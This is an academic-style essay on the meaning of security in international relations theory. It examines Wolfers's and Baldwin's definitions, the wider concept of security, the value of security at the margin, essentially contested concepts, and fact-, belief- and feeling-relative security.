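# The meaning of security under uncertainty, fear and value in international relations theory

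## Security as a question in international relations

International relations is the academic study of how states, and the organisations and peoples around them, deal with one another. Security is among its central subjects, yet scholars disagree about what the word covers and whom it concerns. In an early critique, *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952), the Yale political scientist Arnold Wolfers warned that popular formulas such as "national security" may mean different things to different people, or nothing precise at all. They can appear to offer guidance while letting everyone give a favoured policy "an attractive and possibly deceptive name".

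Wolfers, writing early in the Cold War, recalled that Americans who appealed to the national interest in the 1930s had economic welfare in mind and wanted policy makers to look beyond the demands of particular business interests. By 1952 "national interest" had become practically a synonym for "national security". Even supporters of the St Lawrence Seaway, a plan to open the Great Lakes to ocean-going ships, spoke mainly of its value for wartime defence, while some opponents stressed its vulnerability to attack.

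The vocabulary was fairly new. *The Strange Career of National Security*, on the history site Bunk, describes how the historian Edward Mead Earle, thinking of Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan, proposed the word "security" because he wanted a term that did not suggest "waiting until the enemy is at one's gates". The choice affected policy, since a government that seeks security has reason to act long before anyone attacks. Daniel Drezner writes in *How Everything Became National Security* that the phrase "national security" took hold in American politics only with the Cold War. The National Security Act of 1947 created the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Council but did not define the term.

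Wolfers thought people knew roughly what they meant when they accused a government of neglecting national security, and he did not want to abolish the phrase. He asked them to specify how much security they wanted and by what means. The answer matters because, as David Baldwin (1997) points out in *The concept of security*, appeals to security had justified wars, the suspension of civil liberties and huge shifts of resources over fifty years. The world's military budgets came to more than $1.9 trillion in 2020, about 6 percent of government spending on average, according to figures from the Stockholm institute SIPRI cited in Welch's *Security*, a philosophical study of the concept.

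### Anarchy and the state

Much of the field's concern with security starts from what scholars call anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them from one another. States still trade, sign treaties and conduct diplomacy under anarchy, but a state that is attacked has no police to call. *Political Realism in International Relations*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that realists, an influential school, therefore see international politics as a self-help system in which each state is responsible for its own survival. Self-help can backfire, as in the security dilemma, where one state's precautions make its neighbours less safe and provoke countermeasures.

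Anarchy helps to explain why the state is the usual referent object, the field's term for whoever or whatever is to be made secure. States raise taxes and armies, and most people depend on one for protection against the others. Welch observes that the state has been the main referent object for as long as people have studied or practised international relations, but finds no inherent reason why it should be. In Welch's view, protecting a state has to be justified like protecting anything else, and some states will not deserve it. A case for protecting a country also does not automatically extend to its government, which may endanger the country by spending heavily on minor dangers and very little on grave ones.

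As Wolfers noted, the word "national" in "national security" puts the demands of the nation ahead of those of individuals, smaller groups and mankind as a whole. Buzan and Hansen (2009), in *The evolution of international security studies*, count the choice of whose security to protect, the nation's or someone else's, among the four central questions of security studies. Two of the others are whether military matters should come first, and whether dangers from inside a country count as well as dangers from abroad.

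### Two meanings of "threat"

The word "threat" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. An earthquake threatens a city as a source of harm, while a kidnapper threatens a family by warning that harm will follow unless they comply. Scholars use the word in both ways. In *Thinking about threats* (1971), Baldwin asked what the phrase "A threatens B" conveys. He found that game theorists used "threat" for something A undertakes in order to change B's behaviour, while social psychologists used it for B's anticipation of harm, so that B might feel threatened by an A that did not exist.

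Half a century later the confusion had grown worse, according to *Building from the Brain* (Landau-Wells, 2024), which studies how international relations scholars use the idea of threat perception. Some scholars use "threat" to mean military capabilities, others coercive messages, and others general uncertainty in the environment. Landau-Wells proposes two terms based on plain English: "threat-as-danger", for anything that someone perceives as dangerous, and "threat-as-signal", for a statement of a conditional intention to harm. These terms clear up a great deal, but the first ties danger to someone's perception of it, and a source of harm can exist before anyone notices it. It is simplest to use "threat" for a possible source of damage, intended or not, and "conditional warning" for a statement of a conditional intention to harm.

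Law and strategy can both treat a conditional warning as an act. The United Nations Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against other states, and Reichberg and Syse begin their ethical analysis of such warnings, in *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, with that phrase. Strategists distinguish warnings meant to preserve the status quo (deterrence) from warnings meant to force a change (compellence). Compellence is much harder. In *How Coercive Diplomacy Works*, Weiss (2025) puts its historical success rate at 35 percent and adds that a warning must be both believable and truly conditional. The condition matters because a target that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason to comply.

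Russia's war in Ukraine shows that threatening language can be a poor guide to actual danger. The American broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, concludes that most of these were frightening allusions to Russia's arsenal, or symbolic gestures that involved no change in the readiness of its nuclear forces. Few even took the clear form of "do this or else". At least once, however, in late September and early October 2022, public and secret evidence indicated that Russian military leaders were preparing the ground for a possible nuclear detonation. Perkovich worries that if people call every menacing remark a threat and nothing happens, they may stop paying attention before a serious threat is made.

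### Four schools of thought

Scholars also disagree about what makes states insecure. Realists stress competition in international politics. As Korab-Karpowicz summarises in the Stanford entry, they see states as the principal actors, each concerned with its own security and struggling for power. Neorealists, the dominant realists of recent decades, attribute insecurity mainly to anarchy itself.

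Rationalists explain a government's actions as choices based on what it expects to gain and lose from each option, given what it knows of its rivals' strength and resolve. Landau-Wells notes that many rationalist models treat leaders as weighing battle deaths and lost territory the way they would weigh financial losses.

The cognitive approach studies how decision-makers think. Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) is its landmark work and inspired a large literature on how leaders notice, interpret and misread one another's conduct. This research can explain why two officials who read the same intelligence reach opposite conclusions about a rival.

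Constructivists hold that what states fear and want depends on shared ideas, identities and the history of their dealings with each other. In 1952, Wolfers guessed that Canadian policy makers believed the United States would not be tempted to attack them, however good the opportunity. A constructivist would explain this belief by the relationship between the two countries, since the balance of forces could hardly explain it. Some scholars close to this school study securitization, the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat that justifies exceptional measures.

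### How the study of security widened

During the Cold War most security specialists studied armies and nuclear weapons. Baldwin writes that they treated any issue military force bore on as a security issue and consigned the rest to "low politics". He thinks their real subject was military force more than security. In an earlier article Baldwin (1996) argued that scholars writing on national security at the start of the Cold War took a broader and more useful approach than those writing at its end. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *The New Security Thinking* (1998), a review of the North American literature, likewise found that much of the supposedly new work returned to older concerns, including non-military means and the link between domestic affairs and national security.

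Proposals to widen the subject appeared well before the Cold War ended. Lester Brown published one in 1977 and Richard Ullman another in 1983. The best known is *Redefining Security* (1989), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Jessica Tuchman Mathews, who had served on the National Security Council. *Ecological Security*, a later account of environmental thinking about security, calls the article a landmark. Mathews started from the 1970s, when Americans expanded the definition of national security to include international economics after seeing how strongly other countries' policies affected their own economy. She wanted a similar extension to resources, the environment and population.

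Mathews wrote that environmental decline occasionally leads directly to conflict, most often where countries share scarce water, but more commonly weakens the economy, which in turn destabilizes politics. In Haiti, farmers had lost so much soil to deforestation that bulldozers cleared it from the streets of Port-au-Prince in the rainy season. Many of the Haitians who fled to the United States by boat were escaping the brutality of the Duvalier regimes, but she argued that many were also escaping the impossible task of "farming bare rock". This explanation is plausible, and she grants that repression and ethnic conflict also drive people out. But the article offers no way to tell how much of the exodus came from erosion and how much from dictatorship, and its claim that Haiti would never be politically stable until it was reforested goes beyond the evidence given.

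Two other cases in the article do not fit easily into the older picture of security. Bangladesh could not prevent its floods without the cooperation of Nepal and India, so the state remains the thing to protect but cannot do the protecting alone. The second case is damage to the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. It involved no enemy, no intention to harm and no warning, conditional or otherwise. Manufacturers had introduced chlorofluorocarbons, a class of industrial chemicals, after thorough tests found them benign, but nobody had considered their effect on the upper atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists announced a hole the size of a continent over Antarctica. Scientists had debated ozone loss for more than a decade, yet no one had predicted the hole and no theory could explain it.

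Others widened the concept of security further, to include disease and the individual person. Officials and advocates began to describe HIV/AIDS and pandemics as security problems. Writers began to discuss food security and health security, often as parts of "human security", which makes individual people the referent object. *National, Societal, and Human Security* (Daase, 2010) treats the shift from national to human security as a transformation of political language.

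Some scholars criticized this expansion. Responding to Mathews, Ullman and others, Daniel Deudney pointed out that they described environmental problems in language traditionally associated with violence and war. According to Think Global Health, Drezner believes that expanding national security since the Cold War to issues such as pandemics and climate change has made the concept "increasingly meaningless". His objection is close to Wolfers's 1952 complaint, but the attractive label is now applied to many more policies. Baldwin is more measured, arguing that most efforts to redefine security change what governments should attend to but leave the concept largely unchanged.

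### What a threat claim contains

An invented case shows why such disputes are hard to settle. A state learns that its neighbour has bought a hundred missiles, and its defence minister calls them a threat. The minister is predicting a real chance that the neighbour will fire the missiles or use them to extract concessions. The minister is also interpreting the purchase in one way, when it might fit a plan of attack but might equally fit a fear of being attacked or the government's wish to impress its own voters. Finally, the minister is making a value judgement that what the missiles put at risk, whether cities, a disputed province or the freedom to refuse a demand, is worth protecting.

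A critic can dispute the forecast, the reading of the evidence or the judgment of value, and accept the rest. The forecast and the reading of the evidence can fail separately, though they are easily confused. Missiles may go unused for twenty years even though alarm was reasonable on the day they arrived, and a minister who relied only on prejudice may turn out to be right. Better intelligence can improve the reading of the evidence, and time may settle the forecast, but neither can determine how much a disputed province is worth.

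A real case similar to the invented one occurred in May 2002, when Pakistan tested several nuclear-capable missiles during a crisis with India. India's foreign ministry said it was "not particularly impressed by these missile antics", which it said were aimed at Pakistan's domestic audience. The ministry was offering a different interpretation of the tests and a milder forecast, not a judgement about the value of what the missiles could destroy. Perkovich treats the statement as a deliberate move to calm the crisis, so it is poor evidence of what Indian officials privately expected.

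The same elements are present when nobody intends the danger. Baldwin noticed that proposals to widen security mix normative arguments about whose values deserve protection with empirical ones about the nature and size of the threats. Mathews's discussion of Bangladesh raises both kinds of question. She reports an estimate that a two-metre rise in the sea would claim 28 percent of the land where 30 million people then lived. Her wider forecast relies on climate models. She says scientists accept the models' central features almost unanimously, but the size and speed of the warming remain uncertain. Two metres is well above the one to four feet she gives as the projected rise by 2050, so the estimate describes a more distant or less likely future than a hasty reader might suppose. An American official could accept all of this and still reply that the land and lives at stake are Bangladeshi,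 and that US national security is a different matter. No climate model could settle that disagreement, because it is about whose losses count.

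## Security for whom, for which values and at what price

Wolfers thought that every security policy involves value judgments like the American official's about Bangladesh, and he tried to identify them. He wrote that security "points to some degree of protection of values previously acquired". He used "values" to mean goods that a nation holds and wants to keep, such as independence, territory, wealth, rank and special privileges.

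The word "acquired" limits security to protecting what a state already has. A government that sets out to conquer a province wants more than security. Wolfers put rulers who accept greater danger for the sake of new gains in a separate category, which included "mad Caesars" bent on glory and idealists who would take their country to war to free enslaved peoples. In practice the distinction can be unclear, because a state that seizes a foreign base to protect its trade then has to protect the base as well. Wolfers noted that the logical end of this process is world domination.

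*Being Sure and Living Well* (Daemen 2022), a philosophical study of security and well-being, does not restrict security to what someone has already acquired. On this account, someone who has signed a contract to start work next month already has security of that job without yet holding it. This seems right for individuals, though one could reply that the worker has acquired the contract. In international politics the restriction is worth keeping, because without it a government could claim to be defending the security of any territory it expected to gain.

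### Why states differ

Wolfers argued that nations have no standard security policy to copy, though people who call for a policy of national security often assume that nations have always pursued one and that a country that strays from it will suffer. In 1952 most countries were making sacrifices for independence and territorial integrity, but some had at times protected much more. The United States, when its independence was in no danger, had focused mainly on its citizens' foreign investments and markets. Others protected less. Britain was doing little to strengthen Hong Kong, the Czechs had not fought the Soviet Union for their independence, and many Western Europeans argued that rearmament would destroy things they valued more.

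States also face different dangers and disagree about remedies. Canada was clearly less exposed than Iran or Yugoslavia. After the First World War, France sought security by keeping Germany militarily powerless, while President Wilson expected more security from treating the defeated enemy fairly. Wolfers suspected that the nations most sensitive to danger are those that have recently been attacked or, like the United States, have suddenly lost their safety after enjoying it for a long time.

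All this presupposes that security comes in degrees, as wealth and power do. General Jacob Devers, whom Baldwin quotes, disagreed, arguing that "if we are only half secure, we are not secure at all". But absolute security is unattainable, so by his standard no country has ever been secure. Welch makes the same point with the *Titanic*, which was in no danger from icebergs on the morning of 14 April 1912 and in grave danger just before midnight. Over the longer term, it was never perfectly safe from them. Wolfers thought that only a state capable of ruling the world could hope for absolute security, and that it would then face the same fears inside its own borders.

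Wolfers's moral argument starts from the fact that more security is always possible, so someone has to decide how much is enough. Extra security means higher taxes, fewer social benefits, longer military service and sometimes deaths. Anyone who recommends it is claiming that the gain justifies these sacrifices, and others can ask whether that claim is right. Wolfers was answering writers such as the diplomat George Kennan, who denied that state behaviour should be judged morally. Wolfers asked whether the United States should make a deal with fascist Spain, or even start a preventive war against the Soviet Union, if either would make Americans safer. He suspected that those who claimed to keep morality out of politics would defend such a war as a liberation of enslaved peoples.

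Wolfers did not think morality always favours restraint, because a government can also be blamed for neglecting its people's safety. He accepted that a nation has a right, perhaps a duty, to protect values "to which it has a legitimate title". His argument shows that security policies are open to moral judgment, but it is much less helpful for making that judgment, because the standards he suggests for the right level of security, "adequacy" and "fair share", are open to dispute.

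### Baldwin's definition and the earthquake

Wolfers had also described security as "the absence of threats to acquired values". Baldwin found "absence of threats" ambiguous and in 1997 reworded the definition as "a low probability of damage to acquired values". He used earthquakes to illustrate the change. A state can build up forces to deter an invader, which makes an attack less likely. Building codes don't make earthquakes less likely, but they still make the state more secure because fewer buildings fall down, which lowers the probability of damage.

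Baldwin's definition therefore covers dangers without an enemy, such as Mathews's ozone hole, just as well as an invading army. Baldwin says his wording does not significantly change Wolfers's meaning, but the difference is larger than he suggests. A well-built city on a fault line lacks security by Wolfers's definition because it still faces a threat, but it may have a good deal of security by Baldwin's.

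The new wording also has a gap, because it includes the probability of damage but not the amount. One country may have a 5 percent chance of losing a fishing ground, and another a 5 percent chance of losing its capital. Nobody would call them equally secure, and explaining why requires saying what each could lose. Baldwin therefore argues that the definition means little until someone specifies whose security is in question and which values it covers. Those values can include peace of mind, so his approach allows for feeling safe as well as being safe.

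### Seven questions for one policy

Baldwin adds five specifications for pursuing security to the two that define it. A hypothetical policy illustrates all seven. A cold country of five million people imports nearly all its natural gas through one pipeline from a larger neighbour. Its energy minister proposes, in the name of national security, to build underground storage for 60 winter days' supply.

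The minister has to say whose security the storage will serve. It could serve the residents who heat their homes with gas, the factories that burn it or the state. Baldwin accepts any answer, from a single individual to the whole international system, as long as the minister gives one. If the minister chooses the residents, the values at stake are their lives and health in winter. The minister may also want to protect the country's freedom to refuse the neighbour's demands, but that freedom belongs to the state, so the policy would then have a second referent object. Lists of values to protect tend to grow, and that of Harold Brown, a former US defense secretary, included economic relations with the rest of the world "on reasonable terms". Baldwin warns that if national security covers everything a country values, the term means almost the same as national welfare and no longer distinguishes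 one goal from another.

The minister must decide how much security to seek. Each year there is an 8 percent chance that a long interruption will leave homes cold, and the storage would cut that to 2 percent. A neighbour might close the valve to extract concessions, or an earthquake might break the pipe. Storage helps against both threats but does little against a lasting rise in the price of gas. Baldwin complains that Americans who spoke of the "Communist threat" during the Cold War often failed to say whether they meant ideology, economic pressure or armies, which made it hard to debate how large the threat was.

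The alternatives to storage are insulation, a second pipeline, a compromise with the neighbour and, at the extreme, military force. Storage costs 120 million dollars a year, which the health ministry had hoped to spend on hospitals. Baldwin objects to defining core interests as those a state pursues whatever it must give up, because a rational policy maker has no such interests. The last question is the time period over which security is sought. Baldwin observes that a high fence, a fierce dog and a big gun may protect a household from its neighbours in the short run, but that befriending them may work better in the long run. The storage could be ready in two years, while better relations with the neighbour might take twenty but make the storage unnecessary.

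For most purposes, Baldwin wants only some indication of how much security is sought, for which values of which actors and against which threats. Anyone comparing policies also needs the other three of his seven answers, which are the means, the cost and the period. In this case, a critic who accepted every figure could still object that the minister had left out the factories' workers, or that insulation would save the same lives for less.

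### What security is worth

The minister's colleagues might reply that security comes before hospitals. Baldwin calls this the prime value approach and traces it to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that life without security would be "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short". Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Without security, people could not enjoy prosperity, freedom or any other good.
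2. Whatever people need in order to enjoy every other good is worth more than any other good.
3. Security is therefore worth more than any other good, and governments should put it first.

Utilitarian philosophers made similar arguments. Daemen quotes John Stuart Mill, who called security "the most vital of all interests" because nothing beyond the present moment would be worth having if someone stronger could take it away the next instant. Jeremy Bentham argued that people, unlike animals, suffer and enjoy by anticipation, so they need a guarantee against future losses as well as protection from present ones.

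Baldwin replies by applying the same argument to breathable air. Nobody could enjoy prosperity or freedom without air either, and the same is true of drinkable water, food and, in many places, shelter. The second step would make each of them worth more than all the others, which is impossible. It is a mistake to infer the value of a little more of something from how bad it would be to have none. A glass of water is worth a great deal to someone stranded in a desert but nothing to someone drowning in a lake. Mill's argument has the same weakness. It shows that total insecurity would be ruinous, but not how much a fairly safe person should give up to be safer. Daemen thinks security is generally good for people but finds that it can sometimes make their lives worse.

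Baldwin adds that people do not behave as if security came first. Prehistoric people left the safety of their caves for food, water or adventure, and even countries at war spend some money on clothing and housing. This refutes the claim that everyone always puts security first, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that they should, because people may be reckless.

A more cautious view, the core value approach, treats security as one of a few goods that are more important than all others and that governments should therefore provide first. Baldwin objects that its supporters must justify which goods they include and exclude. They also cannot justify spending anything on other goods, because a government can always buy more security. The approach also gives no guidance when two core values conflict, as when a country could keep its independence only by letting its people freeze.

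Baldwin prefers the marginal value approach, which Wolfers and the defence economists of the 1950s also used. It assumes that resources are limited, that no amount of them can provide complete security and that, past some point, each additional dollar adds less security than the one before. A rational government will therefore spend on security only as long as the next dollar does more good there than elsewhere.

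For example, the country can build the gas storage in blocks of 30 days' supply, each costing $60 million a year. A long interruption would cause $5 billion in damage, and each block halves the chance of one.

| Blocks built | Yearly chance of damage | Expected yearly loss avoided by the last block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | – |
| 1 | 4% | $200 million |
| 2 | 2% | $100 million |
| 3 | 1% | $50 million |
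| 4 | 0.5% | $25 million |

If 60 million dollars spent on hospitals would bring benefits worth 80 million, the government should build only two blocks. A third block would make the country safer, but spending the money on hospitals would do more good.

The example also shows a flaw in the comparison with water. Baldwin says that the more security people have, the less they are likely to value an increment of it. But in the table, every percentage point is worth the same 50 million dollars, whether the chance of damage falls from 8 percent to 7 or from 2 to 1. The returns diminish because each block removes fewer percentage points than the last. This version of the argument is stronger because it doesn't require people to care less about danger as it decreases. Both versions still require a price for damage, and the figure of 5 billion dollars already includes a judgment about what cold,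 illness and death are worth.

Baldwin also wants to keep the importance of security out of its definition. Ullman, an early advocate of widening the concept, counted something as a national security threat only if it "drastically" lowers a population's quality of life or "significantly" narrows a state's choices. That definition rules out minor threats to national security, and so decides in advance any comparison between security and other goods, such as hospitals. Baldwin concedes that his approach departs from common usage, since people often call something a security issue to say that it is important.

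### When survival is at stake

Trade-offs are hardest to accept when survival is at risk. Kenneth Waltz, the leading neorealist, wrote that under anarchy "security is the highest end" and that states can pursue other goals only if their survival is assured. Baldwin asks which of a state's values have to survive, and how much assurance is enough. Some chance of destruction always remains, so a state that waited for complete assurance would never pursue its other goals.

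Wolfers had answered a similar argument by pointing out that survival has rarely been at stake, especially for the major powers. Most of what states call security protects their rank, possessions and privileges. Even when a state's survival was in danger, it did not always come first, as the Czechs showed. Some Europeans and Asians of Wolfers's day thought it useless to prevent a Russian conquest by a war that would kill much of the population and destroy most of the cities. They were weighing the survival of a state against that of its people, and the marginal approach applies to this choice as it does to any other.

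Human extinction is a harder case for the marginal approach, and neither Wolfers nor Baldwin works through it. The approach can handle very large losses. If an interruption of the gas supply did 50 billion dollars' worth of damage instead of 5 billion, the same arithmetic would justify five blocks of storage instead of two, and no more. But extinction would leave nobody to recover, to be compensated or to enjoy the hospitals. Some people conclude that no finite sum can represent the loss. If they are right, any reduction in the probability of extinction, however small, is worth any sacrifice, and the marginal approach leads to the same conclusion as the prime value approach.

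That conclusion is difficult to act on. If the loss is infinite, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point and cutting it by a millionth of a point both have infinite expected value, so we cannot use expected value to rank the two measures. Yet a government has to rank them, because money spent on guarding against one cause of extinction cannot be spent on guarding against another, and some must go to feeding the people who do this work. Even when survival is the only goal, scarcity forces comparisons, and comparing measures at the margin is then more useful than declaring that survival comes first.

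Still, the risk of extinction weakens the case for the marginal approach. Baldwin's cave dwellers risked their own safety for their own benefit. A government that tolerates a small chance of extinction for economic growth imposes the risk on people in other countries and on generations who will never share the benefit or have a say. People routinely trade safety for other goods, but this does not show that anyone may make this trade on behalf of everyone. The calculation also needs a probability, and there may be no reliable one for an event that has never happened. Marginal reasoning can compare ways of reducing the danger, but it does not settle the moral questions of how much danger is tolerable and who may decide.

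### Is security an essentially contested concept?

These disagreements are so deep that some scholars think people will never agree on what security means. The idea comes from the philosopher Gallie (1956), who argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that people endlessly dispute the proper use of certain concepts, such as art, democracy and the Christian tradition. He held that respectable arguments sustain these disputes but that no argument can resolve them.

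Gallie explained the idea with an imaginary sport, similar to skittles, that has no points, referees or end of season. The champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, while others concentrate on direction, height or spin. Each team's supporters call it the true champions and try to win over the rest. They all agree that the title is worth having but disagree about what earns it. Any team's style may also turn out to have unexpected merits when conditions change.

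Gallie drew several conditions from this case. The concept must credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently, and must be open to change in ways nobody can predict. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the concept and must defend that use against them. Gallie argued that supporters of fast bowling and supporters of straight bowling share a concept, rather than talking about different things, if all their styles derive from an earlier team, or a tradition of teams, whose authority they all accept.

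Buzan proposed security as an alternative to power and peace, the two ideas that had dominated thinking about international relations, and classified it as an essentially contested concept. Baldwin doubts this classification for two reasons. First, such a concept must express a value judgment, as calling a team the champions does, but a state with more security than another is not necessarily better, just as a state with more land is not. (Neorealists, who picture states as competing for security, might disagree.) Second, Gallie required the parties to engage one another, but neorealists ignored Wolfers's conception of security. Baldwin concludes that the confusion arises because scholars have explained the concept inadequately. Twenty-five years later Welch agreed, and complained that rival meanings of the word were still "rarely in conversation with each other".

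Baldwin is persuasive about the general meaning of the word. Mathews and a Cold War general could both accept "a low probability of damage to acquired values" and still disagree about how much soil and missiles matter. Gallie's last condition also counts against classifying security as an essentially contested concept, since there is no original model of a secure country that all schools try to follow. But Baldwin goes too far when he reads Gallie as excluding policy disputes. Gallie did say that it is usually wise to treat endless practical disputes as conflicts of interest or taste, but he argued that some are more than that. One of his main examples was democracy, which political parties fight over constantly. Arguments about whose security matters can likewise have good reasons on several sides and no agreed way to settle them.

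The thesis that security is an essentially contested concept has little bearing on how to define it. The strongest version holds that no conception of security is preferable to another, which would make Baldwin's exercise futile. A weaker version, which Baldwin can accept, holds that some conceptions are better than others but none is best. He criticises Buzan for using the thesis as a reason not to offer a precise definition, since parties to a dispute over such a concept are supposed to defend precise views of their own. He also rejects Buzan's claim that the concept contains "contradictions", such as the one between the security of black and white South Africans. Baldwin argues that these were conflicts between groups of people and that a clear definition can describe both sides.

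### Why a theory of value is needed

A definition of security that can describe both sides gives no reason to protect either. White South Africans under apartheid held privileges and wanted to keep them, so those privileges were acquired values in the plain sense of the term. Wolfers could have denied that they had a legitimate title to those privileges, but he did not say what makes a title legitimate.

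In *What Is Worth Securing, and Why?*, Welch (2022) asks whether states care about everything they should, and whether they care too much or too little about the things they do care about. He thinks these questions rarely come up in practice, and that without answers to them nobody can know whether a government is spending wisely on security. Answering them requires a theory of value, which explains which things are good and what makes them good.

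Welch distinguishes intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, from extrinsic value, which it has through its connection to something else. In his theory, a thing is worth securing only if it has intrinsic value or leads, through a chain of causes, to something that does. He argues that we can be highly confident of the intrinsic value of only three things without relying on controversial religious or metaphysical doctrines. These seem to be pleasure, happiness and love, the goods he discusses at greatest length in this context. Security policy cannot protect happiness directly, so it can only protect things of extrinsic value. The gas storage is worth building only if it keeps homes warm, warmth keeps people healthy and health helps them to be happy.

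Unusually, this theory puts the ecosphere (the part of the Earth that sustains life, together with the life in it) first among the things to be secured. Welch ranks it first because he values the state only for what it does, denies that individual human beings or humanity as a whole have intrinsic value, and sees no reason to think that the three goods are uniquely human. Human extinction would still be a terrible loss on this view, because it would end human happiness and love. Many people will find that explanation inadequate and insist that human lives matter in themselves.

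The main difficulty, as their objection suggests, is that theories of value are as disputed as theories of security. Daemen describes three views of what makes a life go well. Hedonists count only the quality of a person's experience, desire theorists count whether people get what they want, and objectivists, including Daemen, list things that are good for people whatever they feel or want. The country's residents might want to be independent of their neighbour's gas even though the dependence never troubles their daily lives. A desire theorist can count that wish in favour of the storage, while a hedonist can do so only if satisfying it would make someone feel better.

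Welch admits that the diversity of people's values and religious commitments severely challenges his project, though he sees trends that may weaken these challenges. His claim is most convincing in a modest form. A cabinet can often agree to keep homes warm without agreeing why warmth is good, because nearly every theory of value supports it. When ministers must choose between a wetland and a naval base, those theories may support different choices, and a minister who claims to have no theory will be relying on one without examining it.

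## Being safe, believing it and feeling it

People who agree about what is worth protecting can still disagree about how safe it is. After the First World War, France demanded extra security guarantees, arguing that its position was exceptionally dangerous. According to Wolfers, other members of the League of Nations suspected the French of hysteria and wanted an objective evaluation of how secure France was.

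Wolfers thought the dispute illustrated a gap between two senses of security. A nation is objectively secure to the extent that nothing threatens its acquired values, and subjectively secure to the extent that it does not fear an attack on them. In 1952 some weak and exposed nations considered themselves safer than the far more powerful United States considered itself. Before the Second World War the American government and public had made the opposite mistake, and were slow to notice that their country could now be attacked.

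But Wolfers also conceded that the chance of a future attack "never can be measured 'objectively'" and is always a matter of judgement and speculation. If he was right, it is unclear what the League's members were asking for.

### What "objective" can mean

Wolfers's concession is about measurement, and a quantity can exist even if nobody can measure it. A lake holds an exact number of fish at any moment, whether or not anyone counts them. Likewise, France in 1923 may have faced a definite degree of danger that no general or diplomat could have worked out.

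A probability is harder to check than a number of fish, though, because it cannot be observed even afterwards. Wolfers claimed too much in saying that hindsight sometimes shows "exactly how far" a nation's reaction departed from a rational one. At Versailles in 1919, the French insisted that the German danger would not become acute for some ten years, and Wolfers credited them with more foresight than the British, who were ready to offer short-run guarantees. Germany did invade in 1940, but unlikely things also happen, so we cannot tell from the invasion alone whether its probability in 1923 was 80 percent or 10 percent. Nor does the invasion settle what a sensible observer should have believed in 1923, which depends on the evidence available then.

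"Objective" can therefore refer to what eventually happened, to how probable it was at the time, or to an impartial judgement of the evidence. The League had no way to measure the probability directly, but its members could reasonably ask for an impartial judgement, which depends on warrant (good grounds for a belief). They were not ideal judges, because any member that gave France a guarantee might have to honour it, and so had a motive to find the danger small.

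Objective security is best understood as the probability itself. Philosophers disagree about what such a probability is. *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being* (Herington 2019) lists the main candidates: how often events of a given kind happen in the long run, a built-in tendency of the world, or the degree of belief that an ideally informed observer would have. Long-run frequencies work better for heart attacks than for German invasions of France, because there have been few such invasions. An ideally informed observer could judge the probability of either, but governments have no such observer to consult.

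The laws of nature may fix everything in advance. Every probability would then be 0 or 1, and a person who came through a seemingly dangerous year would never have been in danger. Herington assumes instead that the future is open, as people generally do when they speak of a narrow escape.

### Fact, belief and feeling

Herington's complaint about the old distinction is that "subjective security" runs together what people believe about their safety and how they feel about it. He defines three kinds of security, each for a person S, a good G such as health or a home, and a time t:

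- **Fact-relative security** is the actual chance, as the world stands at t, of S's enjoying G. What S thinks or feels makes no difference to it.
- **Belief-relative security** is the probability that S herself gives to enjoying G, in view of her beliefs at t. She need not have a figure in mind, since her other beliefs may imply one.
- **Affective security** is "an emotional state of calm assurance".

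The good has to be specific. If clean water reaches a village on any given day with a probability of 99.9 percent, independently of other days, tomorrow's supply is very secure. But the chance of clean water every day for twenty years is less than one in a thousand.

People who believe they are safe usually feel safe too, and vice versa, but Herington gives two exceptions. People with anxiety disorders may believe that they are safe and still feel no calm. An undocumented migrant who takes medication for anxiety may feel calm while expecting to lose their job, home and freedom. This feeling of calm is an old meaning of "security". The Latin *securitas* literally meant freedom from care, and Cicero called it the "object of supreme desire".

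Philosophers disagree about what it is to feel secure. Herington gives the example of a lost toddler who finds her parents again. Daemen thinks she feels relief more than security, and that emotional security is simply the absence of fear. *On the Affect of Security* (2019) offers a third account, in which the feeling is confidence in one's ability to act competently and effectively. That fits a skilled climber better than an airline passenger, who can feel secure while doing nothing. The absence of fear fits both, and it is also how Wolfers understood the feeling.

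### Ava, Bao and Carol

Herington imagines three women to find out which kind of security makes a life better. Their lives have been equivalent up to their thirtieth birthday, when each has a heart scan. Ava learns that she has a defect with a 30 percent chance of killing her each year. Bao has the same defect, but the laboratory mixes up the results and she is told she is healthy. Carol is healthy and knows it. For the next ten years the three make the same choices and enjoy the same successes, and on their fortieth birthday all die in a car accident.

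Ava and Bao are very lucky to get that far. The chance of surviving one year with the defect is 0.7, so the chance of surviving ten is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 percent. If their hearts fail independently, the chance that both women survive ten years is about one in 1,250. Herington needs this improbable story, in which the defect never affects either woman, to separate being at risk from coming to harm.

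Anyone choosing among these lives in advance would take Carol's. Herington instead judges the lives after they are over, when all the facts are known. He concludes that Ava's was worse than the others and that Bao's was as good as Carol's. From this he infers that only belief and feeling contribute directly to well-being.

A hedonist can easily accept this, since fear presumably spoiled part of Ava's decade, while Bao never felt her danger. Herington answers the objection that false calm is bad for people because it makes them careless. He says the harm comes later, from mistaken beliefs. He thinks it is best to have accurate beliefs about danger without feeling fear. Daemen is less sure, since a person who feels no fear may be slower to run from a robber.

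A desire theorist could say that Bao wanted to be free of risk and wasn't. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein defends a view of this kind, which she calls the Risk Harm Thesis. Herington answers with a dilemma. If every actual desire counts, even when its satisfaction goes unnoticed, then someone on the subway who hopes that an attractive stranger returns the attraction is better off if the stranger does, even if they never find out. Herington finds this implausible. If only the desires of a fully informed person count, then a fully informed Bao would know that the defect would never hurt her and would have little reason to mind it.

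The answer about the informed Bao works only because Herington tells her story knowing how it ends. When Bao was thirty, nobody could have known how it would turn out, and a good doctor who knew about her heart would have been alarmed. Of a hundred women with the same heart and the same peace of mind, about 97 would be dead by forty. Herington accepts that fact-relative security is valuable in advance, as a means to almost everything else. His conclusion therefore doesn't justify a government in calming people instead of protecting them.

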